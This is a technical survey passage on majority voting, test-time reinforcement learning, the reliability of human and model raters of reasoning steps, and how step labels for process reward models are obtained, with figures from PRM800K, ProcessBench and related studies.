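Varying the prompt is an easy way to make the voters less alike. Nitarach tested this on 50 olympiad-level problems from a 2026 competition, with eight attempts per problem by the open model gpt-oss-120b. When every attempt used the same prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three mixtures of prompts, which included instructions to start with small cases or to work backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38. The same-prompt runs ranged from 34 to 42, so these results show no clear effect in either direction, although Nitarach concludes that more variety lowers the score.

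Some right answers apparently lost the vote. According to the competition's hosts, the same model got about 45.5 of the problems right at least once in 20 attempts. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how many right answers were outvoted, because 20 attempts are more likely than eight to include a right answer.

More votes can also leave less time for each attempt. In the same competition, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems with 8 attempts and 26 problems with 32 attempts, because all the attempts shared one time limit.

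Different models can make the same mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of them and the best single model on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since there are only a few wrong options. The weaker models may also have outvoted the best one, and on a new subject nobody would know in advance which model is best.

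*SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible jury of three from five strong small judges. The best of the ten juries was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best individual judge. Letting judges debate was worse, and no debating group was more accurate than its strongest member.

A majority is not always the best threshold. Suppose five independent votes decide whether to prune a partial solution, and each is right 60 percent of the time. Requiring at least three votes to prune loses 32 percent of the good partial solutions and removes 68 percent of the bad ones. Requiring at least four loses only 9 percent of the good ones but removes 34 percent of the bad ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to show that shared errors can change which threshold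 is best. A program that assumes independent votes may therefore choose the wrong threshold.

### Free-form answers and confident votes

Self-consistency cannot be used on essays or summaries by counting matching answers, but a language model can compare them. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) gives a model all the candidates and asks it to select the most consistent one. On math problems, this performed as well as ordinary voting and did not require answers in the same format. On programming tasks, it performed as well as voting based on running the programs, but did not need to run them. It also improved summaries of long documents and answers to open-ended questions.

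The same prompt could be used to compare partial solutions, but it would favor the most typical one. That is useful if unusual candidates are mostly mistakes, but it would penalize an original essay plan or the only proof that avoids a common error.

Other methods give more weight to confident samples. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes on GSM8K by the probability the model assigned to each solution. Accuracy was 59.9 percent with the total probability, which shrinks with every extra token. Correcting for length raised it to 74.1 percent, about the same as the 74.4 percent from an unweighted vote. The corrected probabilities were similar for right and wrong solutions, so weighting by them made little difference.

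Nitarach's system weighted each solution's vote by 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), where entropy measures how uncertain the model was about its tokens. A solution with an entropy of 0.4 counts as three votes, and one with 0.9 counts as two. Adding these weights to another model left its score at 8 out of 10, but ten problems are too few to tell whether the weights help.

Confidence is attractive for unfinished work because a program can read it before there is an answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines the confidence at position i as

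C<sub>i</sub> = −(1/k) Σ log P<sub>i</sub>(j)

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. With k at 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31. A high value means that the model has nearly settled on one token. That token may still be wrong, for instance if the model has a habit of writing that 25 percent of 80 is 25.

### Training on the majority answer

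A majority answer can also replace an unknown correct answer in training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The model trains on these rewards, and then the process repeats.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 after training on the same problems without their answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

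At the start of the AIME training, only 37 percent of the labels were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were. A wrong label still gives the correct reward to any wrong answer that differs from it, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the right answer is 15 and eight solutions end in 12, 12, 15, 9, 7, 30, 4 and 21. The label is 12, the most common answer. The last five solutions get 0, as they would with the right label, so five of the eight rewards are correct.

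Yet in this example, both rewarded solutions are wrong, and the correct one gets no reward. Reward accuracy can therefore be high even when training reinforces wrong solutions. The overall gains probably come from problems where the majority was right, and from learned behaviors that carry over between problems, such as finishing within the length limit.

If training rewards the most common answer and that answer is wrong, training can reinforce the mistake. Suppose 40 percent of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, 30 percent give the right one, and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. After one round, about 57 percent of samples would give the wrong answer.

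| Round | Popular wrong answer (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 57 | 21 |
| 2 | 73 | 14 |
| 3 | 84 | 8 |

Agreement can more than double while accuracy falls by almost three quarters. Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of collapse when a small Qwen model trained on AIME 2025. Its labels were almost always wrong, but the share of samples that agreed with them approached 100 percent, and accuracy fell to zero. With Zuo and colleagues' method, the same model's accuracy on math questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent.

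Wang and colleagues propose making smaller updates when the vote is close and replaying earlier solutions on which all the samples agreed. With these changes and a modified vote, the model reached 45.3 percent on MMLU-Pro instead. Their method matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It mainly addresses unlucky samples, since a mistake that wins by a large margin is treated as reliable and gets a full update.

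He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence strengthen the preferences it started with. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell, and how soon it fell depended mainly on the starting model. Training on small sets of problems avoided this collapse even when all the initial preferences were wrong, so a wrong majority does not always cause collapse. CoVo, one of the methods they list, rewards consistency in the intermediate reasoning as well as agreement on answers. This is closer to scoring unfinished work, but it still depends on the model's own tendencies.

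An outside check can keep voting from reinforcing a popular wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the votes, so that a less common answer can win.

### When is agreement evidence?

Agreement is evidence of correctness if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's majority answers are right, and 70 of every 100 right ones are shared by at least 80 percent of the samples. If only 10 of every 100 wrong ones are shared that widely, an answer with that much agreement has a 70 / (70 + 10) = 88 percent chance of being right. If a common misconception raises the 10 to 60, the chance is only 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent for majority answers overall.

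The first case is more likely when there are many possible answers, the samples use different reasoning, and wrong samples tend to reach different answers. This is often true of math problems with numerical answers, and in the 2022 tests, Wang and colleagues found that higher agreement on GSM8K went with higher accuracy. It is less true of yes-or-no questions, where all wrong samples give the same answer. Agreement among samples generated without randomness is uninformative, because the model writes practically the same solution every time.

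A developer can find out which case applies by measuring accuracy at different levels of agreement on problems with known answers. These problems should be about as hard as the new ones, and the developer has to repeat the measurement after any training that rewards agreement. For unfinished work, the developer should measure how often the partial solution favored by the vote leads to a right answer, because a model can be good at agreeing on answers but poor at choosing steps.

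Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Running a program can provide that evidence. If a model votes for the same essay plan five times, the votes show only that it consistently prefers that plan. Finding out whether the plan leads to a better essay requires readers who did not write or choose it.

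## How reliable are human raters of reasoning steps?

Trained people judge the steps of easy mathematics fairly consistently, but they agree much less on hard problems. On research-level questions, even experts' reference solutions are sometimes wrong. Human ratings matter even when no person takes part in a search, because researchers use them to train and test other evaluators. If the ratings contain mistakes, a good evaluator can score badly on a test, and a new one can learn to make the same mistakes.

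### How people labeled PRM800K

The best-known collection of human step ratings is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was collected. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and raters labeled each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (doubtful, such as a valid step that is a poor idea). Developers who use the data can decide whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

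The instructions to raters defined the labels differently. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress toward the solution, and any other step is negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral by the first description and probably negative by the second. Under both descriptions, raters had to judge more than validity. In the Game of 24, a rater who noticed that 24 can't be reached after 4 + 9 = 13 would probably mark that step neutral, while one who didn't might mark it positive.

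Lightman and colleagues gave raters the correct final answer, which they thought could help raters clear up their own misunderstandings. They did not provide a reference solution because they thought it might bias raters toward one method.

In the first phase, which produced about 5 percent of the labels, raters saw several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This process was slow, the alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

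In the second phase, raters received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This took about as much work as judging a whole solution, since a person who can't look up the answer has to find a mistake to know that the solution is wrong. It also allowed a cleaner comparison with labels based on final answers, because both kinds of label show that a flawed solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. However, second-phase labels don't cover what happens after that mistake, including whether the solver corrects it.

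Lightman and colleagues chose most of these solutions for having a wrong final answer but a high score from their best PRM at the time, and they retrained that PRM between ten rounds of labeling. Only 13 percent of the second-phase solutions ended in the right answer. A rater who compared the two answers therefore usually knew that there was a mistake to find, which is easier than deciding whether there is one. Someone rating a partial solution to a new problem would not have that hint.

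Before the second phase, each rater labeled 30 control problems on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only raters who agreed with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time could continue. Each round then included 10 to 20 more control problems, which the researchers used to remove raters whose work had declined too much and to prepare lessons on common mistakes.

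The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding the control problems and the steps that raters could not complete leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

The earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) used a different rule. Its raters had a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The second condition concerns whether a step can lead to the solution, so 4 + 9 = 13 would be a major mistake here, although it is true.

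The researchers had a fifth of these solutions labeled twice. They then removed raters who often disagreed with others, along with problems that raters had found ambiguous. This eliminated about 20 percent of the data and left 9,856 step labels. The cleaning probably made the remaining labels more accurate, but agreement on the cleaned data overstates how well people would agree on the full set. The same applies to ProcessBench, which dropped about 30 percent of its solutions.

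### What does a rating cost?

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human step labels as high in quality but expensive and limited in scale. Their cost depends mostly on the material. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review one short piece of code. The Hard2Verify experts needed about two and a half hours per olympiad-level solution. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the code review would cost about $42 and the olympiad solution about $125.

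If one label took a minute, one person working full-time would need about 13,300 hours, or nearly seven years, to produce 800,000 step labels. At the Hard2Verify pace of 16 minutes per step, the same work would take more than a century.

Checking can also take nearly as long as solving. According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), experts often have to work through a long solution themselves in detail before they can spot its errors. For research problems, such work can take a day or more. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report in *TheoPhysEval* that one of the researchers needed about a day to adapt a calculation from his own earlier paper to a new problem. They estimate that other experts would have needed several days without AI.

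People can therefore realistically provide training data and test labels, but rarely scores during a search. A beam search that keeps five partial solutions at each of three levels needs at least 15 judgments for a single problem, which would take more than 12 hours at 50 minutes each.

### How much do raters agree?

Researchers usually check ratings by having two raters judge the same steps and counting how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because raters who mark most steps as right will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

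κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater handed out the same mix of labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 steps:

| Steps each rater marks as right (%) | Agreement expected by chance (%) | Kappa |
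|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 82 | 0.44 |
| 95 | 90.5 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the two raters each mark five steps as wrong, but no step is marked by both. They still agree on 90 percent of the steps because neither marks the rest as wrong.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to help write checklists for math problems, with items such as expanding a certain product correctly. Then gpt-oss-20b and two of the researchers independently judged whether 100 solutions met a total of 664 items. The model and the researchers agreed on 89.3 percent of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. Chance agreement works out to about 55 percent, so their agreement was 34 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 45.

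The model and the people agreed less about location, choosing the same step 80.7 percent of the time when both tied an item to a particular step. Neither figure measures how often the two people agreed with each other.

Another check in the same work shows why raw percentage agreement isn't enough. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the checklist items were valid and accepted 98 percent of them. Two researchers agreed with its verdicts on 92 percent of a sample of 100 items. If that sample was typical, a person who accepted every item without reading it would have agreed with Gemini about 98 percent of the time.

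Agreement also depends on what raters have to decide. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that search for documents before they answer. Members of the research team rated the steps of 50 solutions, and their ratings matched the labels of the model used to produce the training data 84 percent of the time. A second audit compared that model's labels with those of a frontier model. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the question was whether a thought added useful new information. Reasoning made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate. But of the three tasks, rating intermediate reasoning is the closest to judging an unfinished solution.

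People also agree more when the question is specific. The contractors in the code study agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug. They agreed less on whether it covered all the serious problems, and often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

Difficulty matters as well. Among ProcessBench's annotators, agreement fell from 96 percent on flawless grade-school solutions to 48 percent on flawed olympiad ones.

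When a forecast is made, there is no reference solution to check it against. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test of how well language models predict real events. People and a model scored the reasoning behind 170 forecasts from 1 to 5 on the same five criteria, such as how well the forecast combined its evidence. The people did not know which model had written the reasoning or how the judging model had scored it. Their scores differed from the judging model's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94 percent were within one point.

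Without a correction for chance, the average gap of 0.42 is weak evidence that the judge could tell good reasoning from bad, because five-point scales often produce small gaps. If people gave half the forecasts a 3 and half a 4, a judge that always answered 4 would have an average gap of 0.5 and would never be off by more than one point.

### Can two raters agree and both be wrong?

When two raters label steps as right or wrong, they agree if both are correct and also if both are mistaken. The agreement rate combines the two cases:

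agreement = P(both correct) + P(both mistaken)

In the checklist study, the person and the model agreed on 89.3 percent of the items. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be correct about 94 percent of the time. But they would agree just as often if each were correct only 80 percent of the time and they made most of their mistakes on the same items. Both would then be wrong on 14.65 percent of the items, and exactly one of them would be wrong on 10.7 percent.

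Raters who have the same information and instructions are likely to share some mistakes. A wrong reference solution or a false claim that resembles a well-known theorem can mislead both people and models. In Prophet Arena, the judge's prompt included an example that human experts had scored. This probably brought the judge's scores closer to human scores, whether or not the human scores were right.

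When gpt-oss-20b judged the same solutions ten times in the checklist study, its verdicts on the items agreed 98.3 percent of the time. Its disagreements with people were therefore mostly not random, but this consistency doesn't show whether the model or the people were right.

To show that a rating is accurate, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on another rater's opinion. Xie and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with final answers and found that correct solutions met 74.2 percent of the recommended checklist items, while incorrect ones met 24.7 percent. This evidence is useful, but some items name the right answer, so a solution with a wrong answer can't meet them. Researchers can also check ratings against errors they planted themselves, since they know where those errors are, or, for code, against the results of running the program.

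### When the reference is wrong

Experts can make mistakes in the reference solutions used to grade other work. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web, but the researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems, and the experts' corrections showed that the model had been right each time.

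The physicists had chosen problems in their own fields, so lack of expertise is not a good explanation for the errors. The final answers were numbers that would be very hard to guess, so the corrected solutions are unlikely to have matched the model's by coincidence.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for such errors in six collections of physics problems. Physicists reviewed disputed cases in their own subfields and attributed 308 errors:

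| Source of the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flawed question or wrong reference solution | 194 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| Mistake by the model | 19 |

Most of these cases came from problems on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so the table does not show how often references are wrong in general. CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter physics problems written by experts, gives a better idea because the reviewers examined all 50 questions. They found a flaw in 30 of them.

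Many flaws were missing assumptions rather than wrong calculations. One question in another set asked for the energy of a system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A rater who uses one convention and marks the other convention's answer wrong has made no mistake in the physics.

The reviewers could see the model's responses, so a convincing response may have influenced some of their decisions. This is less of a concern for CritPt, a set of research-style problems, because Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions and the reviewers derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers matched the reviewers' solutions in 87.5 percent of attempts on the corrected questions.

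Errors in a reference matter more as models improve. Suppose a reference is wrong on 6 of 100 problems and a model is wrong on 2 others. They disagree on 8 problems, and the model is right on 6 of those. Graded against the reference, the model would score 92 instead of 98, and a perfect solver would score 94.

Researchers can catch some of these errors by rechecking both the model's answer and the reference whenever the two disagree. But this check misses any mistake that appears in both, because the two then agree.

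These cases concern final answers, which are easier to compare than steps. Step labels on equally hard material could well contain more undetected errors, because a mislabeled step often doesn't visibly conflict with anything else.

### Why is hard material difficult to rate?

Human raters can miss errors because they lack specialized knowledge. The contractors in the code study had a median of five years' experience with Python, but they sometimes did not know the library that a program used. McAleese and colleagues considered this the second most important reason that people missed bugs. The most important was that people wrote shorter reviews than models did, and the third was that some bugs were hard to find.

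In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to compare two solutions to a competition programming problem and choose the one that worked, without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. They might have done better with more time or if they could have run the programs, but people who rate half-finished work often have limited time and no program to run.

Convincing text makes errors harder to see, and the way researchers select solutions can make this worse. The PRM800K raters mostly saw wrong solutions that a PRM had rated highly. Labels for these solutions are more useful for training, but the solutions are harder to rate than a random sample. People who review the partial solutions that survive a search face a similar problem. An evaluator has already removed the ones with errors it could detect, so the remaining errors tend to be less obvious.

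Fatigue may also make raters less reliable, especially on the long, repetitive solutions in PRM800K's first phase. Control problems can show that a rater's work is getting worse, but not whether the cause is fatigue, carelessness or harder material. They also work only if the researchers labeled them correctly.

### Does it help to show raters a model's criticism?

McAleese and colleagues tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. To create training examples with known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that people would rank highly.

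One of CriticGPT's critiques concerned a function that was supposed to open only files in a directory called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted a file in "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security flaw, but it also complained that the function couldn't write to files, although the task had not asked for that ability.

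Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63 percent of the time. Raters preferred critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT to those by unaided contractors 60 percent of the time.

People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but they also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that did not exist. CriticGPT alone reported even more of both, so the person's main contribution was to filter the model's comments. Contractors saw the model's critique before writing their own, and they often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added new ones. This saves work, but it could also discourage people from looking for problems the model missed.

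CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. It reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, and when it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of the supposedly flawless answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24 percent figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted criticisms they could not check.

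The critiques did not help significantly in the competition programming experiment. The model had needed many attempts to solve these problems, and a single critique usually could not identify what was wrong with a failed attempt. Current models are far better at finding errors than the GPT-4 of 2024, so these rates are out of date. But the risk of shared mistakes remains, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones.

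If raters recorded a judgment before seeing the critique, researchers could at least measure this influence. They could use steps with known errors to count how often a critique changed a right label to a wrong one and how often it corrected a mistake.

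## Do people, models or sampled completions give the best step labels?

Process reward models trained on human step labels have found errors better than those trained on labels from sampled completions or from a 2024 language-model judge. The source of the labels has made little difference when the model only has to pick a solution with the right answer. Stronger judges since then may label steps as well as people do, and some newer methods need no step labels.

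### How a process reward model learns

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a score at the end of each step, so the model scores every step in one reading of the problem and solution. Because it reads from left to right, it gives a step the same score whether or not later steps exist.

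Training requires a label y for each step, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the model gives the step a score r between 0 and 1, the usual penalty is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a step labelled correct, the penalty is 0.11 if the model's score is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training reduces the average penalty over many steps, so the model learns to predict whatever the labels measure, which can be validity or promise.

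To rank whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. It usually multiplies them, takes the lowest, or uses only the last:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The minimum favors the solution with even scores, while the product and the last score favor the one with a doubtful third step.

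Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is right, given that the earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. Multiplying tends to favor short solutions, since five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77 and twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67.

If the scores estimate promise, each one covers the rest of the solution, so a later score replaces the earlier ones. A solution whose promise goes from 0.5 to 0.5 to 1.0 is almost certain to succeed, but the product of its scores is only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score generally worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge. The differences were small. One PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had a best-of-8 accuracy of 65.4 percent with the last score and 64.3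 percent with the product.

### Counting completions that succeed

Monte Carlo estimation labels a step by sampling completions from it and checking their final answers, so nobody has to read the steps. If 2 of 8 completions reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 0.25 and its hard label is "correct", because a hard label requires only one success. If all eight fail, the soft label is 0 and the hard label is "wrong".

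Monte Carlo estimation requires the right answer to every problem it uses, so it can't label steps in an essay or in an attempt on an open problem, although a PRM trained on other problems can still score them. Zhang and colleagues collected about 500,000 problems with known answers for this purpose. The method also takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions, so 860,000 such solutions would need almost 69 million.

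Hard labels depend heavily on how difficult the problem is for the solver. If each completion succeeds with probability p, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>:

| Chance that one completion succeeds (%) | Chance that the step is labeled correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 34 |
| 25 | 90 |
| 50 | 99.6 |

On an easy problem, a solver might recover from a wrong step in a quarter of its completions, and the step would then be labeled correct 90 percent of the time. On a hard problem, a valid step might lead to the right answer in only 5 percent of completions, and it would be labeled wrong about two thirds of the time.

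Requiring more than one success would remove some of the undeserved "correct" labels but mislabel more of the valid steps. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found that PRMs got worse as the required number rose.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels for the same PRM800K steps. They used seven Qwen models to write the completions, and the labels matched on 61.0 to 66.5 percent of the steps, depending on the model. Using a larger model did not fix the disagreement, since the labels matched on 63.1 percent of steps with a general model of 32 billion parameters and 66.5 percent with a mathematical model of 1.5 billion.

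### The Qwen comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of step labels. They trained PRMs on labels from each source, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics.

Two of the PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, one with hard Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which analyzed each solution step by step and stopped at the first error it found. The remaining PRM was trained on 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K, excluding overlaps with the test problems.

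The table shows ProcessBench F1 for each collection of problems, the average F1, and the percentage of problems solved with best-of-8 selection on seven other sets.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

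The PRM trained on human labels had the best average F1, with less than a third as many samples as the PRMs trained on other labels. The human labels covered only problems from MATH, but that PRM also did best on the two olympiad-level collections.

Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on GSM8K, where the solver usually succeeds from a valid step. On the olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on these labels had an F1 about as high as an evaluator could get by guessing without reading the solutions. It located the first error in 12 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and rejected 46 percent of the flawless ones, as one would expect if many valid steps in its training data had been labeled incorrect because the solver failed later.

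Best-of-8 selection reversed the order, with Monte Carlo labels first and human labels last. All three PRMs did worse than majority voting, which solved 66.2 percent.

### Why did best-of-8 reverse the order?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Suppose only one of eight solutions has the right answer, and it includes a false claim that did not affect the result. A PRM that detects the claim may give this solution a low score and pick a wrong solution whose error it missed. A PRM that misses the claim is more likely to pick the right answer, so Best-of-8 favors it even though it is worse at checking steps.

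ProcessBench contains 521 flawed solutions with right answers. On average across its four collections, a PRM trained on human labels found the wrong step in 38.2 percent of them. One trained on Math-Shepherd, an open collection of Monte Carlo labels, found it in 3.8 percent. A model could hardly learn to find such errors from Monte Carlo labels, because these labels mark a wrong step as correct whenever a completion reaches the right answer.

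The reversal is small, however. Human and Monte Carlo labels were one point apart, and more than two thirds of that gap came from one of the seven sets, Minerva Math. How the scores were combined mattered almost as much. All three results came from multiplying the scores, and using the lowest score instead raised the PRM with human labels from 64.9 to 65.6 percent.

Later work gives mixed evidence. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with newer Qwen3 models. Training on outcomes alone gave higher best-of-N accuracy than training on step labels alone (74.2 against 72.0 percent) but a lower F1 (56.2 against 58.3). However, when Xie and colleagues improved their Monte Carlo labels, best-of-8 accuracy and F1 both rose. A PRM's best-of-8 score is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges steps, though good error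 detection doesn't always make it worse at choosing answers.

### How much does the comparison prove?

The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is the best controlled, because both PRMs were trained on the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, mostly wrong ones that the PRM800K researchers picked because they looked convincing. Some of the advantage of human labels may therefore come from more instructive examples.

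ProcessBench also tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, which is what the PRM800K raters marked. Monte Carlo labels measure whether a solver can still succeed from a given step. Their low F1 is good evidence that they are poor labels for whether a step is valid, but it does not show that they are poor labels for whether it is promising, which may matter more in a search.

The result for judge labels is the most likely to be out of date. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an F1 of 61.2 when it judged ProcessBench solutions directly, and the PRM trained on its labels scored 46.5. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on the same test, and judges have improved since. A PRM trained on labels from a current judge could well beat the 56.5 scored by the PRM trained on human labels. It is hard to predict by how much, since the new PRM may again score well below its judge.

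An experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that accurate labels may matter more than detailed ones. They replaced the step labels on human-labeled solutions from PRM800K with one label per solution, which recorded only whether the solution contained an error. A PRM trained on these labels performed almost as well as one trained on all the step labels. The single labels still came from people who had read the steps, so they were more reliable than labels based only on the final answer.

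### Keeping the labels that agree

Monte Carlo estimation and a judge tend to make different mistakes, so a label is more trustworthy when both methods produce it. Suppose Monte Carlo estimation correctly locates the first error in 50 percent of flawed solutions and a judge does so in 60 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 30 percent of the solutions and both are wrong on 20 percent. If they choose the same wrong location in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong label for 4 percent of all the solutions. Keeping only the solutions on which they agree would therefore retain 34 percent, and 88 percent of the retained labels would be right.

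Zhang and colleagues call this consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if both methods agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40 percent of the 860,000. The resulting PRM had a much higher F1 than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

In this experiment, the benefit of using sampled completions along with the judge, rather than the judge alone, was that training needed fewer solutions. Labeling took more computation, because every solution needed both a judgment and sampled completions.

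Hard and soft labels gave similar results on a larger set of 3 million samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues think soft labels blur the distinction between right and wrong steps, since many valid steps get a label well below 1. Soft labels based on only eight completions are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the solver's true success rate is 50 percent.

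Their final PRMs used consensus filtering and hard labels:

| PRM | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| 72 billion parameters | 78.3 | 69.3 |

The smaller PRM had an F1 12 points higher than the judge that had helped label its training data, although the judge was ten times its size. It is unclear how much of this difference came from filtering and how much from more data. The filter may also have removed many of the hardest solutions, since the two labelling methods probably agree more often on easy ones.

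The advantage over voting did not hold for every solver. On solutions by a 72-billion-parameter model, the smaller PRM scored 69.9 percent in best-of-8 selection, slightly below the 70.2 percent from majority voting.

Another test used the PRMs to choose among unfinished solutions. A solver proposed eight versions of each step, and the program kept the one the PRM scored highest. With the larger PRM, this solved 66.6 percent of the problems, compared with 62.5 percent for a majority vote over eight complete solutions. But a reward model that scored only finished solutions reached 66.5 percent by picking one of eight. Judging every step added almost no benefit, perhaps because a solver that keeps only one partial solution can't recover from a bad choice.

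Xie and colleagues corrected doubtful labels instead of discarding them. They first used a language-model judge to discount completions that had succeeded only by revising the step. They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels and used it to rescore its own training data. Where its score differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score and began training again.

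| Labels | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Corrected by the judge | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Then revised by the PRM | 57.4 | 75.9 |

Majority voting, which needs no training, reached 75.8 percent on these problems, so the PRM only matched it even after these corrections. The second correction can also overwrite a correct label when the PRM assigns high confidence to a wrong one.

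### Can a model learn without labels or answers?

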